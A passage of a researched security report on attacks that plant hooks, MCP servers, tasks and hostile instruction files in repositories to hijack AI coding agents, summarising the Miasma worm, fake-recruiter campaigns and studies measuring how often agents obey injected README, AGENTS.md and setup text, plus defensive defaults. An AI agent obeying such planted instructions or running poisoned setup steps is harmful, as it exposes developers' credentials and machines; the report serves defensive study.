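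Florescu had erased and rebuilt both his computers in mid-May, but this didn't help either, because reinstalling a computer doesn't cancel GitHub tokens. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, a follow-up based on a scan of 11 June, explains that GitHub groups the tokens for one application under a single authorisation. Cancelling individual tokens leaves the others working, so a victim has to revoke the whole authorisation.

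The first commit in each repository was fairly conspicuous, since it was on the main branch under the name of GitHub's automation account. The attacker had also hidden a second commit on a side branch, under Florescu's own name, with a plausible title and a false date, in one case as early as November 2023. SafeDep found the same disguise in other people's projects. Of the 808 commits it catalogued that introduced the worm, all but three used the name of a real maintainer.

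A maintainer who looks for strange authors will therefore miss most of these commits. Checking the program's hash is no more reliable, because the attacker recompiled the program for different victims. Florescu and SafeDep both recommend searching every branch for `.github/setup.js`, using a clone with no checked-out files so that nothing can run. The maintainers of one software-testing project cleaned only the main branch on 8 June, and three days later SafeDep still found the worm on three other branches.

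### The 73 Microsoft repositories

On 5 June the campaign reached Azure/durabletask, a Microsoft project for building applications on its cloud service. Kurmi (2026) analysed the commit for the security company StepSecurity in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* and found that it added the program and triggers for the same four tools. The commit's title described a change to the source code, but the commit changed none, and it had a false date in March 2020.

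The attacker used the account of a contributor whose access had already been used in an attack in May, when someone published three malicious versions of the project's Python package. StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), offered three possible explanations: nobody had fully replaced the stolen credentials after May, the contributor had opened an infected repository in a coding tool and lost the new credentials, or the attacker had used another person's token and forged the contributor's name. Only the second would mean that planted settings had infected someone at that point, and StepSecurity didn't say which was right.

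Hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists all of them and shows that they went offline within 105 seconds, which suggests an automated sweep. Visitors saw a notice that GitHub staff had disabled the repository for violating the terms of service.

News reports often described all 73 disabled repositories as infected. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that attackers had compromised 73 projects to add a credential stealer, but OpenSourceMalware's list shows only which ones GitHub disabled. GitHub seems to have chosen them more by who owned them than by signs of infection, and it disabled one that held documentation for Windows drivers. OpenSourceMalware called the connection with Miasma circumstantial. SafeDep names two of the 73, Azure/durabletask and Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning, among the infected repositories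 it found. Others may have been infected too, but 73 is a poor estimate of how many were.

The disabled repositories included Azure/functions-action, a component that other organisations' build servers fetch from GitHub when they deploy software to Microsoft's cloud. The takedown therefore broke those deployments. A Microsoft employee first told customers that the cause might be a violation of GitHub's policies, and twelve minutes later called it "an internal management issue".

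A Microsoft spokesperson later said that the company had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content. On 8 June Microsoft added that it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded such content. Some repositories were still offline then, but Microsoft had restored all of them by the next day, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

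### How many repositories

Published counts of infected repositories differ mainly because SafeDep's count kept changing. SafeDep reported more than 100 in an early version of its analysis and 121 in its post of 6 June, and its full list has 123. It compiled the list by searching GitHub for projects that contained both the Claude Code hook and the Gemini CLI hook.

On 11 June it checked the list again and found the worm still in 86 of the 123 repositories. Owners had cleaned 21, and the other 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. Most of the cleaned repositories belonged to Microsoft and a few well-known maintainers. Those still infected included a bank's website, a cryptocurrency exchange and coursework by students at the University of Chile.

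A new search the same day found 37 infected repositories that were not on the first list. Together with the 86 still infected from that list, they brought the number carrying the worm to 123, coincidentally the same as the first count. At least 160 repositories had therefore contained planted files at some point. The true number is probably higher, because GitHub's code search covers only each project's default branch and the worm was often on other branches. SafeDep found it on 665 branches in the 123 repositories.

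### Trust given before the files existed

Suppose a developer cloned mantine-datatable in 2025 and trusted the folder. That was sensible, because the project had a known maintainer and no hostile settings. The developer's next pull after 3 June would have brought in the new agent hook. Claude Code would have run it at the start of the next session without prompting the developer again, because the developer's trust applied to the folder, including any files added later.

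When Mindgard reported this weakness, Anthropic answered that users should rely on pull requests and code review. In this attack, the attacker wrote directly to the main branch with the maintainer's own token, so there was no pull request to review. Codex's review of new hooks would help against a hook like this one, but not against a new MCP server.

Developers also couldn't protect themselves by judging whether a project was trustworthy. Most advice about trust prompts concerns unfamiliar repositories, such as a stranger's sample code. The Miasma worm added commits to projects that people already used, including one of Microsoft's, and it infected them only because a stolen token gave it write access.

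Maintainers can make such commits harder to push. Florescu now requires signed commits on protected branches, where GitHub should reject unsigned forged commits, but side branches often lack that protection. People who only use a project can check what each pull changed in `.claude`, `.gemini`, `.cursor` and `.vscode` before they start an agent or open the editor. SafeDep advises treating these folders as executable code in every review. This is reasonable, but few developers will inspect every pull from a project they have used for years.

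### Fake recruiters who ask for trust

In a campaign known as Contagious Interview, attackers get developers to trust a hostile project by making it part of a job interview. Microsoft (2026) traced the campaign to at least December 2022 and still saw it among its customers in early 2026. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. They hold technical discussions, follow up like a real employer, and send the candidate a coding exercise stored on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket.

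In the older version of the attack, the candidate had to run an npm package from the project. In recent intrusions the candidate only had to open the project in VS Code and agree to trust its author. VS Code then ran the project's task file, which downloaded a backdoor, a program that lets the attackers control the computer remotely.

The trust prompt worked as designed, but the victims answered "yes". A candidate who refuses may be unable to complete the exercise, and Microsoft notes that the attackers exploit the candidate's motivation and lack of time. Clearer wording in the prompt would do little to protect someone who believed that running the project was part of the test.

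Microsoft doesn't say whether these victims had older versions of VS Code or had enabled automatic tasks themselves. With the current default, a fake recruiter would have to persuade the candidate to take one more step, such as running the task by hand or installing the project's dependencies. The older form of the attack shows that candidates will often do this.

The most common backdoor in the campaign, OtterCookie, collects source code, documents, cryptographic keys and the contents of the victim's clipboard. The attackers also install tools that record keystrokes and take screenshots. They look for cryptocurrency wallets, password databases and cloud credentials that a developer might hold for an employer. A developer who looks for a new job on a work laptop can therefore expose their current company.

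Microsoft recommends doing coding tests on a separate, temporary virtual machine with no access to work systems. It also suggests looking for cases where an editor starts a command shell that then downloads and runs something. This can reveal the attack even when the victim gave permission, though ordinary development tools sometimes behave the same way.

Elastic, another security company, examined more repositories from such interviews and linked them to North Korea through shared infrastructure and similarities in the code. Some candidates had uploaded the exercise to their own GitHub accounts without knowing that it contained a backdoor, so anyone who opened it there would have seen it under a real developer's name.

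### npm packages that install startup hooks

Miasma is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm whose code the criminal group TeamPCP published in mid-May 2026. The worm had mostly spread through package registries. In one wave on 19 May, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages, according to Hive Security, and used Claude Code startup hooks and VS Code tasks. Malicious packages get identifiers that begin with MAL instead of CVE. For example, MAL-2026-3648 covers npm packages that installed Claude Code startup hooks.

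In these attacks, the attacker's code usually first runs when the victim installs the package, and the hook makes it run again later. Tenable found that the worm searches the developer's home folder for the settings files of AI tools, then adds a startup hook that points to a copy of the malicious program in the same folder.

A hook in a developer's user settings applies to every project they open, including ones the attacker never touched. It also remains after the developer uninstalls the package or deletes the infected project. Anyone cleaning up after such an attack therefore has to check `~/.claude` and similar folders as well as the repositories.

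In an earlier attack, in August 2025, malware spread through Nx, a tool for building software, and used the victims' own copies of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q to search for secrets. Miasma uses agents only to start a separate program. According to SafeDep, the Nx attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories.

### Later waves

Attackers kept using the method after June. In August, a worm linked to the npm package Keyv poisoned hundreds of packages and planted hooks for Claude Code and VS Code, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026). Attackers may also target more tools, since Dataminr found that what appears to be Miasma's published source code can add files for 15 AI coding tools.

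In October an attacker put a Shai-Hulud worm into version 0.5.144 of the npm package tensorlake. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the worm could steal credentials and republish other packages. Republishing packages is the older way Shai-Hulud worms spread.

A related worm appeared in a Ruby package in early November, according to *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026), a report for the security company Socket. The worm runs during installation and tampers with AI coding tools. It can also erase files when the victim revokes a stolen GitHub token. Victims still need to revoke the token, but they should secure their files first.

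### Planted files and actual victims

The number of infected repositories doesn't show how many people the planted settings harmed. A repository can contain a malicious hook that nobody ever triggers, and most public accounts of theft describe attackers getting in by other means.

| Case | Documented harm | Did project settings start the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious Interview | Backdoors on developers' computers | Yes, in some recent intrusions |
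| Florescu's repositories | Hijacked repositories and a four-day lockout | No, the attacker already had his token |
| Azure/durabletask | A misused contributor account and broken deployments | Possibly, but two other explanations remain |
| Microsoft's customers in June | Possible exposure of a small number | Not established |
| An unnamed software company | Stolen secrets and source code | Apparently not |

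Contagious Interview provides the strongest evidence that hostile project settings work against real people. Microsoft observed intrusions in which victims trusted a project and VS Code ran its task. Microsoft doesn't say how many there were, or how many began this way instead of with an npm package. VS Code started the program itself, so these cases don't show that coding agents ran the malicious tasks.

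The evidence for Miasma is weaker. Florescu thinks the token was most likely stolen through a compromised npm dependency, although he can't identify the installation responsible. SafeDep found hundreds of public repositories that the attackers had created to hold stolen data. These repositories show that the wider campaign had many victims, but not whether a particular victim had installed a package, run a test or opened a folder. None of these analyses identifies a developer whose computer was infected by a planted Claude Code or Gemini CLI hook.

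Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported the last case in the table. At a software company, an attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, which was then accepted. The attacker later spread Shai-Hulud to about 100 internal repositories. The Hacker News found nothing to connect this intrusion with the August worm, and Mandiant hasn't explained how the attacker took over the session.

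The Miasma hooks may have caused harm that nobody traced to them. A victim would have little reason to blame an agent that started normally, and the same credentials might have been stolen through an infected package weeks earlier. Finding the cause would require logs of the processes that the agent started, which many developers don't keep.

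## Experiments with hostile instruction files and setup steps

Five files could start Miasma's program, but only the Cursor rule file relied on the model to follow its instructions. Such a file contains only text, which the model may or may not act on, so researchers have to run the attack many times to learn how dangerous it is.

### Why an instruction file carries more weight than a README

An agent opens a README if the task seems to call for it, and the model receives the text as the contents of a file. The agent loads AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md automatically. The open-source agent opencode, for example, puts AGENTS.md in the system context, the part of the model's input that has the most authority.

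Models are supposed to obey instruction files. A legitimate AGENTS.md might include an instruction to run a setup script before the tests, and an attacker can write the same kind of instruction for a malicious script. One common defence against prompt injection is to train models to separate instructions from data, so that they treat a command on a web page only as data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Takedown* that this can't help when the attacker's text arrives as the instruction itself.

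A September 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues covered eight widely used coding agents, all unnamed. All eight loaded instruction files from the workspace, and seven did so without telling the user. Three also added a list of the project's file names to every prompt, so an attacker could write an instruction into a file name. By default, six of the agents asked the user before running shell commands, one let the model decide whether to ask, and one didn't ask. The researchers still found ways to run commands without approval in five of the eight.

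Since then, some makers have limited what an agent can do after it starts following hostile instructions. Claude Code, for instance, now requires the user's approval before changing many settings files. But agents still load instruction files automatically, and in August 2026 opencode did so without checking their contents.

### Instruction files, documentation and source code

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) compared hostile text placed in AGENTS.md, documentation and source code. They ran opencode with a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 100 open-source projects in ten programming languages. In each session they asked the agent to explain the project. The planted text was an instruction to run a harmless script, which printed two markers so that the researchers could confirm it had run. They gave the agent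 broad permissions, so the results don't show whether a careful user would have allowed the script to run.

Day and colleagues call AGENTS.md the most successful of the three places, which they attribute to opencode loading the file as trusted instructions without checking it, but they give no success rate for it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, cite earlier tests in which poisoned rule files hijacked coding editors in up to 84 per cent of cases. Those tests covered other products, so the figure doesn't show how often attacks through AGENTS.md succeed against opencode.

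The paper does give rates for the other two places.

| Location of the text | Condition | Sessions in which the script ran |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the README, 100 projects | Simple code structure | 44.0% |
| | Moderately complex structure | 34.4% |
| | Complex structure | 26.5% |
| README, 10 projects | No security text in the project | 25.7% |
| | AGENTS.md forbids running the project's scripts | 10.2% |
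| Source code, 10 projects | Two folders deep | 38% |
| | Three folders deep | 24% |
| | Four folders deep | 8.5% |

The first group covers 1,261 sessions, and each row of the second covers 1,000. In complex projects in the first group, the agent opened the README almost as often as in simple ones, but the model obeyed it less often. Text deep in the source code failed largely because the agent didn't reach it.

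These rates are comparable only within each group. In a further test on ten projects, the model followed plain text at the start of the README in 8 per cent of the sessions in which it read the file, far below the 25.7 per cent in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 38 per cent for source code doesn't show that instructions are more dangerous in code than in documentation.

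The same test suggests that a model is more likely to obey injected text when it takes the text for system instructions. The model obeyed plain text at the end of a README in only 2 per cent of the sessions in which it read the file. When the researchers added imitations of the markers that separate system messages from other text, the figure rose to 20 per cent. In its recorded reasoning, the model described the passage as system instructions. An attacker who writes to AGENTS.md doesn't need this trick, because the agent itself presents that file's text to the model that way.

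### Hostile installation instructions

Setup steps are a natural place for an attack because following them is often the agent's whole task, and installing a package can immediately run its code. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested this in June 2026 with Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex and Cursor, and reported the results in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They ran the four agents with different models, in nine configurations, and asked each to set up a project and install its dependencies. The request contained no security advice.

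They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. The table totals their results for eight of the attacks across all nine configurations.

| Attack | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 |
| Misspelled name with an innocent explanation | 234 of 270 |
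| Untrusted package source on the local machine | 17 of 90 |
| Untrusted package source on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted package source inside `requirements.txt` | 25 of 90 |
| Package version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Unrelated package suggested by an error message | 90 of 90 |

The researchers also tested the agents on projects without attacks. The agents installed the right packages and gave no false warnings, so they weren't catching attacks just by being suspicious of everything, although this check covered only a few projects.

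Agents were much better at noticing a wrong package name than a wrong package source. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that misspelled packages appear often in the security advisories models learn from, whereas a line that adds another package source is routine in company projects. Installing a vulnerable version is a milder failure than the others because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. In 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code, the model Opus 4.8 installed the package and then named the vulnerability, which gave the developer a chance to upgrade.

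Agents may still be vulnerable to hostile error messages despite the perfect score in the last row. The message in that attack looked suspicious because it named a package missing from the project's documentation. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, instead used a message consistent with the documentation. Claude Code followed a project's setup notes, got an error message with an instruction to run the project's initialisation command, and ran it. The command started a script that fetched the attacker's instructions from the internet, so the repository contained no malicious program to find. The paper reports a single demonstration and doesn't give the model version or number of attempts, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

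### The same model in different agents

Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted source on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI with an identical repository. In the successful runs, the model downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets.

The advantage reversed in another test, where Sonnet 4.6 caught the untrusted internet source in all 10 Copilot CLI runs and in none of the 10 Claude Code runs.

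Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code pausing before it runs a command, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's built-in prompt. The first explanation is doubtful because they ran both agents in headless mode, where nobody could answer an approval prompt. The comparison shows that the choice of agent affects the result, but not which part of the agent is responsible.

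### Repositories poisoned automatically

A poisoned project can attack a coding agent without giving the model any hostile instructions. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which the malicious part was ordinary-looking program code that ran while the agent did its task, for example when it tested its own changes. These attacks only required the model to miss the danger.

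The researchers built a system that automatically generated hostile repositories from 136 harmless projects. It could make up to 12 attempts on each combination of project and type of damage, using failed attempts to guide later ones. It succeeded in 384 of 536 combinations.

| Agent and model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent with V4-Flash | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw with GLM-5.2 | 73.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Luna | 73.1% |
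| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |

The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Planting a backdoor worked in 96 per cent of combinations, altering security settings in 79 per cent, and stealing secrets or deleting files in about 55 per cent. As a baseline, the researchers made a single attempt at a random place in each project. Against DeepSeek's agent, this stole secrets in 2.9 per cent of cases, compared with 76.5 per cent for the full system, so most of the danger came from repeated, targeted attempts. The researchers also ran the same tasks on 80 clean projects to confirm that the tasks did not cause the damage.

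These rates aren't comparable with the README results from Day and colleagues. The README tests repeated one fixed sentence and counted every session, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a success if any of up to 12 attempts worked. Yang and colleagues also replayed the 384 successful repositories on other agents and models, and those results are a fairer guide to how often a single attack works.

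In those replays, the model mattered more than the agent. Changing the model while keeping the same agent moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the agent and keeping the same model moved it by at most 9. This seems to conflict with the tests of installation instructions, but an average can hide large differences in opposite directions, such as those found for Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Yang and colleagues also gave all four agents the same tool protocol, which may have reduced the differences between them.

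### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models resisted better than older ones, but only slightly in some families. Opus 4.8's overall replay rate was 45.3 per cent, but that includes the 88 repositories the system had built to defeat it. Without them, the rate was about 29 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the newer Opus 5. The Chinese GLM family improved more, from an average rate of 55.7 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 28.4 per cent for GLM-5.3.

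Larger models weren't reliably safer than smaller ones in the same family. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own agent, at 61.4 against 53.6 per cent. On installation instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught plausible variants of package names slightly more often than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Neither study tested the strongest models available by December 2026, so the reported rates may overstate the risk for people who use those models.

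Attack text that people have actually planted is much weaker than the researchers' own. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden from human readers but visible to agents. They found 43 attacks, more than half of them aimed at the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. When they replayed the attacks on five models, four never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied in 19 per cent of cases. They also found attack text in the READMEs of only 4 of 2 million repositories.

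The study didn't cover AGENTS.md or other instruction files, and it counted only hidden text. Its low numbers are reassuring about crude attacks on good models, but they are weak evidence about plausible setup steps written in plain view.

### Defences the researchers tested

Day and colleagues added a rule to AGENTS.md telling the agent not to run scripts mentioned in the project's files. This cut the success rate of hostile README text from 25.7 to 10.2 per cent. But in a hostile repository the attacker writes AGENTS.md too, so the rule helps only when the attacker can change the README but not AGENTS.md. Even at the lower rate, if twenty developers each opened such a project once and the sessions were independent, the chance that the script would run for at least one of them would be about 88 per cent.

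Security advice in the user's request helped only against the danger it named. Across three Codex models, Bagmar and Saraf found that telling the agent to verify its package sources raised detection of the source in `requirements.txt` from 0 to 93 per cent, but every run still installed a vulnerable package version. When they instead told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it caught the vulnerable one in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The model could evidently check versions but usually didn't do so during setup unless told to.

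In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a security review, the model identified the package every time, but the package's code had already run.

Their strongest defence is an agent hook for Claude Code that checks the names, sources and versions in each `pip install` command before it runs, and blocks the command if anything looks wrong. The hook doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks, missing only the error-message attack, which the models caught by themselves. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages.

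That result probably overstates how well the hook works, since the researchers tested it on attacks they had designed it to catch. The hook also checks only `pip install` commands and the requirements files they refer to, so an attacker could avoid it by using another installation method, such as `uv sync`. Users or employers have to install the hook in their own settings, because they can't rely on a stranger's project to supply it.

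Nakibly and Babo tested the simpler measure of removing HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display, before the model reads the text. None of the 43 real attacks then worked on any of the five models. But some projects use such comments to coordinate their own agents, and removing them doesn't stop attacks in visible text, such as an ordinary sentence in AGENTS.md.

Yang and colleagues did not test any defences. They advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent, and vendors to put more work into the models. This advice is sensible for malicious code that an agent runs during its task, because a more careful model may notice the code before running it.

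### Persuading the model and bypassing it

Even a very capable model has no chance to inspect code that a project setting runs before the agent calls the model. For example, an attacker could move the malicious code from the package that Opus 4.8 unpacked and rejected into an MCP server that the project's settings approve. Once the user trusts the folder, Claude Code starts that server before the model receives a request.

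The two kinds of attack also differ in how a maker can fix them. A startup flaw usually works every time on an affected version, and the maker can repair it by changing when the program runs, then test that the attack fails. Hostile text has no equivalent patch. Training and security prompts lower its success rate, but nobody can show that the rate is zero for every wording an attacker might try, so approval prompts and sandboxes are still needed.

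An attacker can also use text to get an agent to change its own settings, as in the Copilot and Kiro attacks. Lee and colleagues found that one agent they tested would likewise overwrite its `mcp.json`. The attacker then has to persuade the model only once, because the attacker's command stays in the file even if the user later switches to a more resistant model.

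## Defaults that keep project configuration from loading

A careful model can't stop code that runs before the agent calls the model, so the agent's defaults have to. Makers have used four designs. An agent can ignore a dangerous project setting, hold it back until the user trusts the folder, ask about each item separately, or override the setting whenever it calls an outside program. A fifth design is mostly up to the user, who assumes that hostile code will run and opens the project where that code can do little harm.

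### Settings a project can never supply

As of May 2026, Codex ignores nine keys in a project's `.codex/config.toml` and prints a warning when it finds one, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. One is `openai_base_url`, the counterpart of the Claude Code address setting that leaked users' API keys. Another is `notify`, which names a program for Codex to run for notifications. Users can still set these keys in their own configuration.

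Claude Code treats `bypassPermissions` and some less obvious settings this way. For example, a project's `.mcp.json` can refer to environment variables in a remote server's address or login headers. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reads credential variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `NPM_TOKEN` as empty there, so an attacker can't use the file to send them to their own server. The file can still be used to send a secret stored in a variable with an ordinary name, such as `API_KEY`.

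A repository can make some other Claude Code settings stricter but not looser. For example, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops Claude's file tools from reading outside the project. A repository can turn this on for itself, but it can't turn it off for a user who has it on. This works well for any setting with a strict and a loose value, because teams can still share the strict one.

With these defaults, each developer has to set up by hand what the repository could have supplied. That is minor for an API address but more annoying for hooks and MCP servers, which is probably why Codex and Claude Code still accept those from trusted projects. The design fails if the maker leaves a dangerous setting off the list, or if the agent can edit the user's own settings, as Kiro's could.

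### Waiting for trust

An agent that loads no project configuration until the user trusts the project doesn't need a list of what to block. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex skips the whole `.codex` folder in an untrusted project, including its hooks and rules, but still loads the user's own configuration. The user has to answer one question per folder, and the agent is less capable until they do.

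The earlier cases show three main failures: some agents ran code before the user agreed, some users agreed without understanding the question, and some hostile files arrived after the user had agreed. Agent makers often don't regard the last two as flaws. When PromptArmor pointed out that a project's MCP configuration could run code as Codex started, the reply was that the user was "already accepting the risk".

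Trust can also cover more than the user expects. In a git repository, Claude Code applies trust to the whole repository except any repositories nested inside it. Outside a git repository, Anthropic says that trusting a folder also trusts its subfolders. If a developer once trusted a general downloads folder, a project later cloned into it gets its own trust prompt, but an archive unpacked there without a `.git` folder inherits part of the earlier trust.

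In headless mode, the agent's maker has to decide in advance whether to trust a folder. Gemini CLI has required explicit trust since version 0.39.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Claude Code doesn't require it for the most dangerous items. According to Claude Code's documentation from September 2026, its headless command, `claude -p`, runs the project's agent hooks and starts the servers in `.mcp.json` even in a folder nobody has trusted.

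Anthropic recommends adding `--bare` to scripted runs and plans to make it the default. Bare mode skips the project's hooks, MCP servers and `CLAUDE.md`, but it doesn't accept a subscription login, so the user needs an API key or a cloud provider's credentials. It still applies the project's environment variables and some helper commands, such as one that refreshes an Amazon login. `--setting-sources user` is therefore the more important option for a hostile repository, because it stops Claude Code from reading the project's settings files and `.mcp.json`.

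### Reviewing each item

Codex asks about new or altered command hooks even in a trusted project, and Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. These prompts protect people who trusted a project before a dangerous hook or server was added, but they also add to approval fatigue.

An attacker can avoid the review by using a type of item it doesn't cover, or by changing a script without changing its approved definition. In TrustFall, the approval came from the project's own settings.

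The prompt may also hide the dangerous part of a command. Adversa AI describes an attack called DeepJack, in which a link opens Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server. The command is so long that the dangerous part scrolls out of view. DeepJack doesn't need a repository, but a hostile project could do the same wherever a dialog shows only part of a command.

Users can turn off the review of a project's MCP servers without realising it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code skips the prompt about these servers when a session starts in `bypassPermissions` mode and the user has already accepted that mode's warning. A developer who accepted the warning months ago for their own project won't see the prompt when they open a stranger's repository in that mode.

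### Overriding settings on every call

The agent can leave a hostile `.git/config` in place and override its dangerous options on each git call. Users see no extra prompts, and most lose no functionality. The agent's maker has to override the right options, as grith's test showed, and also keep the list of options current and make sure that every call uses it.

An override for git doesn't affect Yarn or any other program that reads configuration from the project, and it may not cover git commands that the model writes itself. Claude Code partly addresses this in Manual mode by asking before it runs a command that changes to a different folder and then calls git, because git could run that folder's hooks. A prompt like this would have appeared in many versions of the hidden-repository attack on Cursor, though the command would have looked routine.

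### Disposable environments

A disposable environment is a virtual machine or container that the user creates for one project and deletes afterwards. Hostile code still runs there, but the environment contains no login keys, browser sessions or other projects. Nobody has to know which file is dangerous, so this also works against unpublished attacks.

Setting up an isolated environment takes time, and a project that needs a private database or package registry won't work fully without credentials. The agent usually needs an API key, which hostile code can steal. Using a separate key with a low spending limit makes that theft less serious, as long as the key can't access the team's shared files.

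According to Claude Code's documentation from November 2026, Anthropic runs each cloud session in its own virtual machine with limited network access and deletes the machine after a period of inactivity. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside the machine, where a proxy adds them to requests. The machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session.

These sessions still load project configuration. A session with a single repository normally reads its `.claude/settings.json`, and most cloud sessions start project MCP servers without prompting the user. Hostile code could probably also use the session's credential to push to any branch that the user's access and GitHub's branch rules allow. Connecting GitHub access that can't write to anything important is safer for an unfamiliar project.

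Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not a substitute for keeping project configuration from loading. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the disk, including files that hold credentials, and the sandbox doesn't cover agent hooks or MCP servers. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`.

People also undo the isolation themselves when they share their home folder with the container or build the container from the project's own `.devcontainer` settings. Those settings can include `initializeCommand`, which runs on the developer's host machine before the container exists.

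### The five designs against the cases

In this matrix, "yes" means the design alone would have stopped the attack. "If refused" means the design would have given someone the chance to refuse. "Contained" means the code would have run but reached nothing valuable.

| Case | Ignore the project's setting | Wait for trust | Review each item | Override on every call | Disposable environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
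| Folder-open task in Cursor | Yes | If refused | If refused | No | Contained |
| Planted `git.exe` in Cursor | No | If refused | No | Yes | Contained |
| MCP server approved by its own project (CVE-2025-59536 and TrustFall) | If refused | If refused | If refused | No | Contained |
| API requests redirected by Claude Code project settings | Yes | If refused | If refused | No | Partly |
| Program named in `.git/config` | No | If refused | No | Yes | Contained |
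| Git hook in a hidden bare repository | No | If refused | No | Yes | Contained |
| Git hook written by Cursor's agent | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| `bypassPermissions` in a project file | Yes | If refused | If refused | No | Contained |
| Copilot turning off its own prompts | Partly | No | If refused | No | Contained |
| Stranger's settings in headless Gemini CLI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Contained |
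| Miasma's agent hook, arriving in a pull | Yes | No | If refused | No | Contained |
| Task file in a fake job interview | Yes | If refused | If refused | No | Contained |
| Hostile instruction file | Partly | If refused | If refused | No | Contained |

Ignoring project settings does not prevent the git attacks, because git reads the hostile configuration itself. For MCP servers, the agent would need to ignore the project's approval of its own server. The user would then see the normal approval prompt and could still approve the server.

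Overrides protect against a planted `git.exe` because the agent's maker can call git by its full path. They protect against `.git/config` only for options on the maker's list. They work only partly against a hook written by Cursor's agent, since the developer's own later commit would still run it. A disposable environment has a similar gap if the developer copies out the whole folder, including `.git`.

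Requiring the developer to trust a project doesn't help in that case or in Copilot's, because the hostile text can reach the agent while it works in the developer's own trusted project. The requirement would have stopped the attack on headless Gemini CLI, since nobody was there to agree. A separate review would also have stopped it, if the agent treated no response as a refusal. Ignoring or overriding particular environment variables would have helped only with the ones Google had thought of.

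The entry for `bypassPermissions` holds only if the agent shows the trust prompt before it reads the setting, and Claude Code once read the setting first. An agent could ignore instruction files from unfamiliar projects, but the attacker could move the same text to the README. Reviewing the file also gives little protection when the text looks like an ordinary setup step.

Victims of the fake interviews could have refused but agreed. A disposable environment would have protected them, though not any data they typed or copied into it.

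### Present defaults

The dates in this table show how recent the evidence is. "Unclear" marks a gap in that evidence, but the maker may have documented the behaviour elsewhere.

| Product | Before trust | After trust | Needs further review | Headless mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | Rules that restrict the agent, rejections of MCP servers, a few environment variables | Agent hooks, allow rules, most environment variables | MCP servers, unless project settings approve them | Runs project hooks and starts MCP servers without trust; `--bare` skips both |
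| Codex (May to August 2026) | Nothing from `.codex` | Project settings, MCP servers | New or altered command hooks | Unclear |
| Gemini CLI (February to August 2026) | No project settings or `.env` files, if Trusted Folders is on | Project settings, `.env` files, MCP servers | Nothing, even for MCP servers added later | Requires explicit trust since 0.39.1, with a caveat |
| Cursor editor (September 2026) | No trust prompt by default, so project settings load at once | Same as before trust, by default | MCP servers whose command has changed | Not applicable |
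| Cursor command-line agent (May to July 2026) | Setup commands for separate working copies, until the 23 July build | MCP servers | No separate question about MCP servers in Adversa's test | Unclear |
| VS Code with Copilot (2026) | Files can be read and edited; agents, tasks and risky settings are off | Agents, workspace settings, extensions | MCP servers added or changed later; folder-open tasks need a separate user setting | Not applicable |
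| Copilot CLI (May to June 2026) | A planted `git.exe` on Windows, in Cymulate's test | MCP servers | No separate question about MCP servers in Adversa's test | Unclear |

Google's documentation lists Gemini CLI's Trusted Folders feature as off by default, although Adversa AI saw a trust prompt in May.

Claude Code's headless mode is less permissive than its table entry suggests, because it ignores a few parts of the project's configuration in an untrusted folder. For example, it skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning. Oddly, it still runs the project's hooks, which can execute any program, even though it ignores a rule that only allows `npm test`.

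### Which settings win

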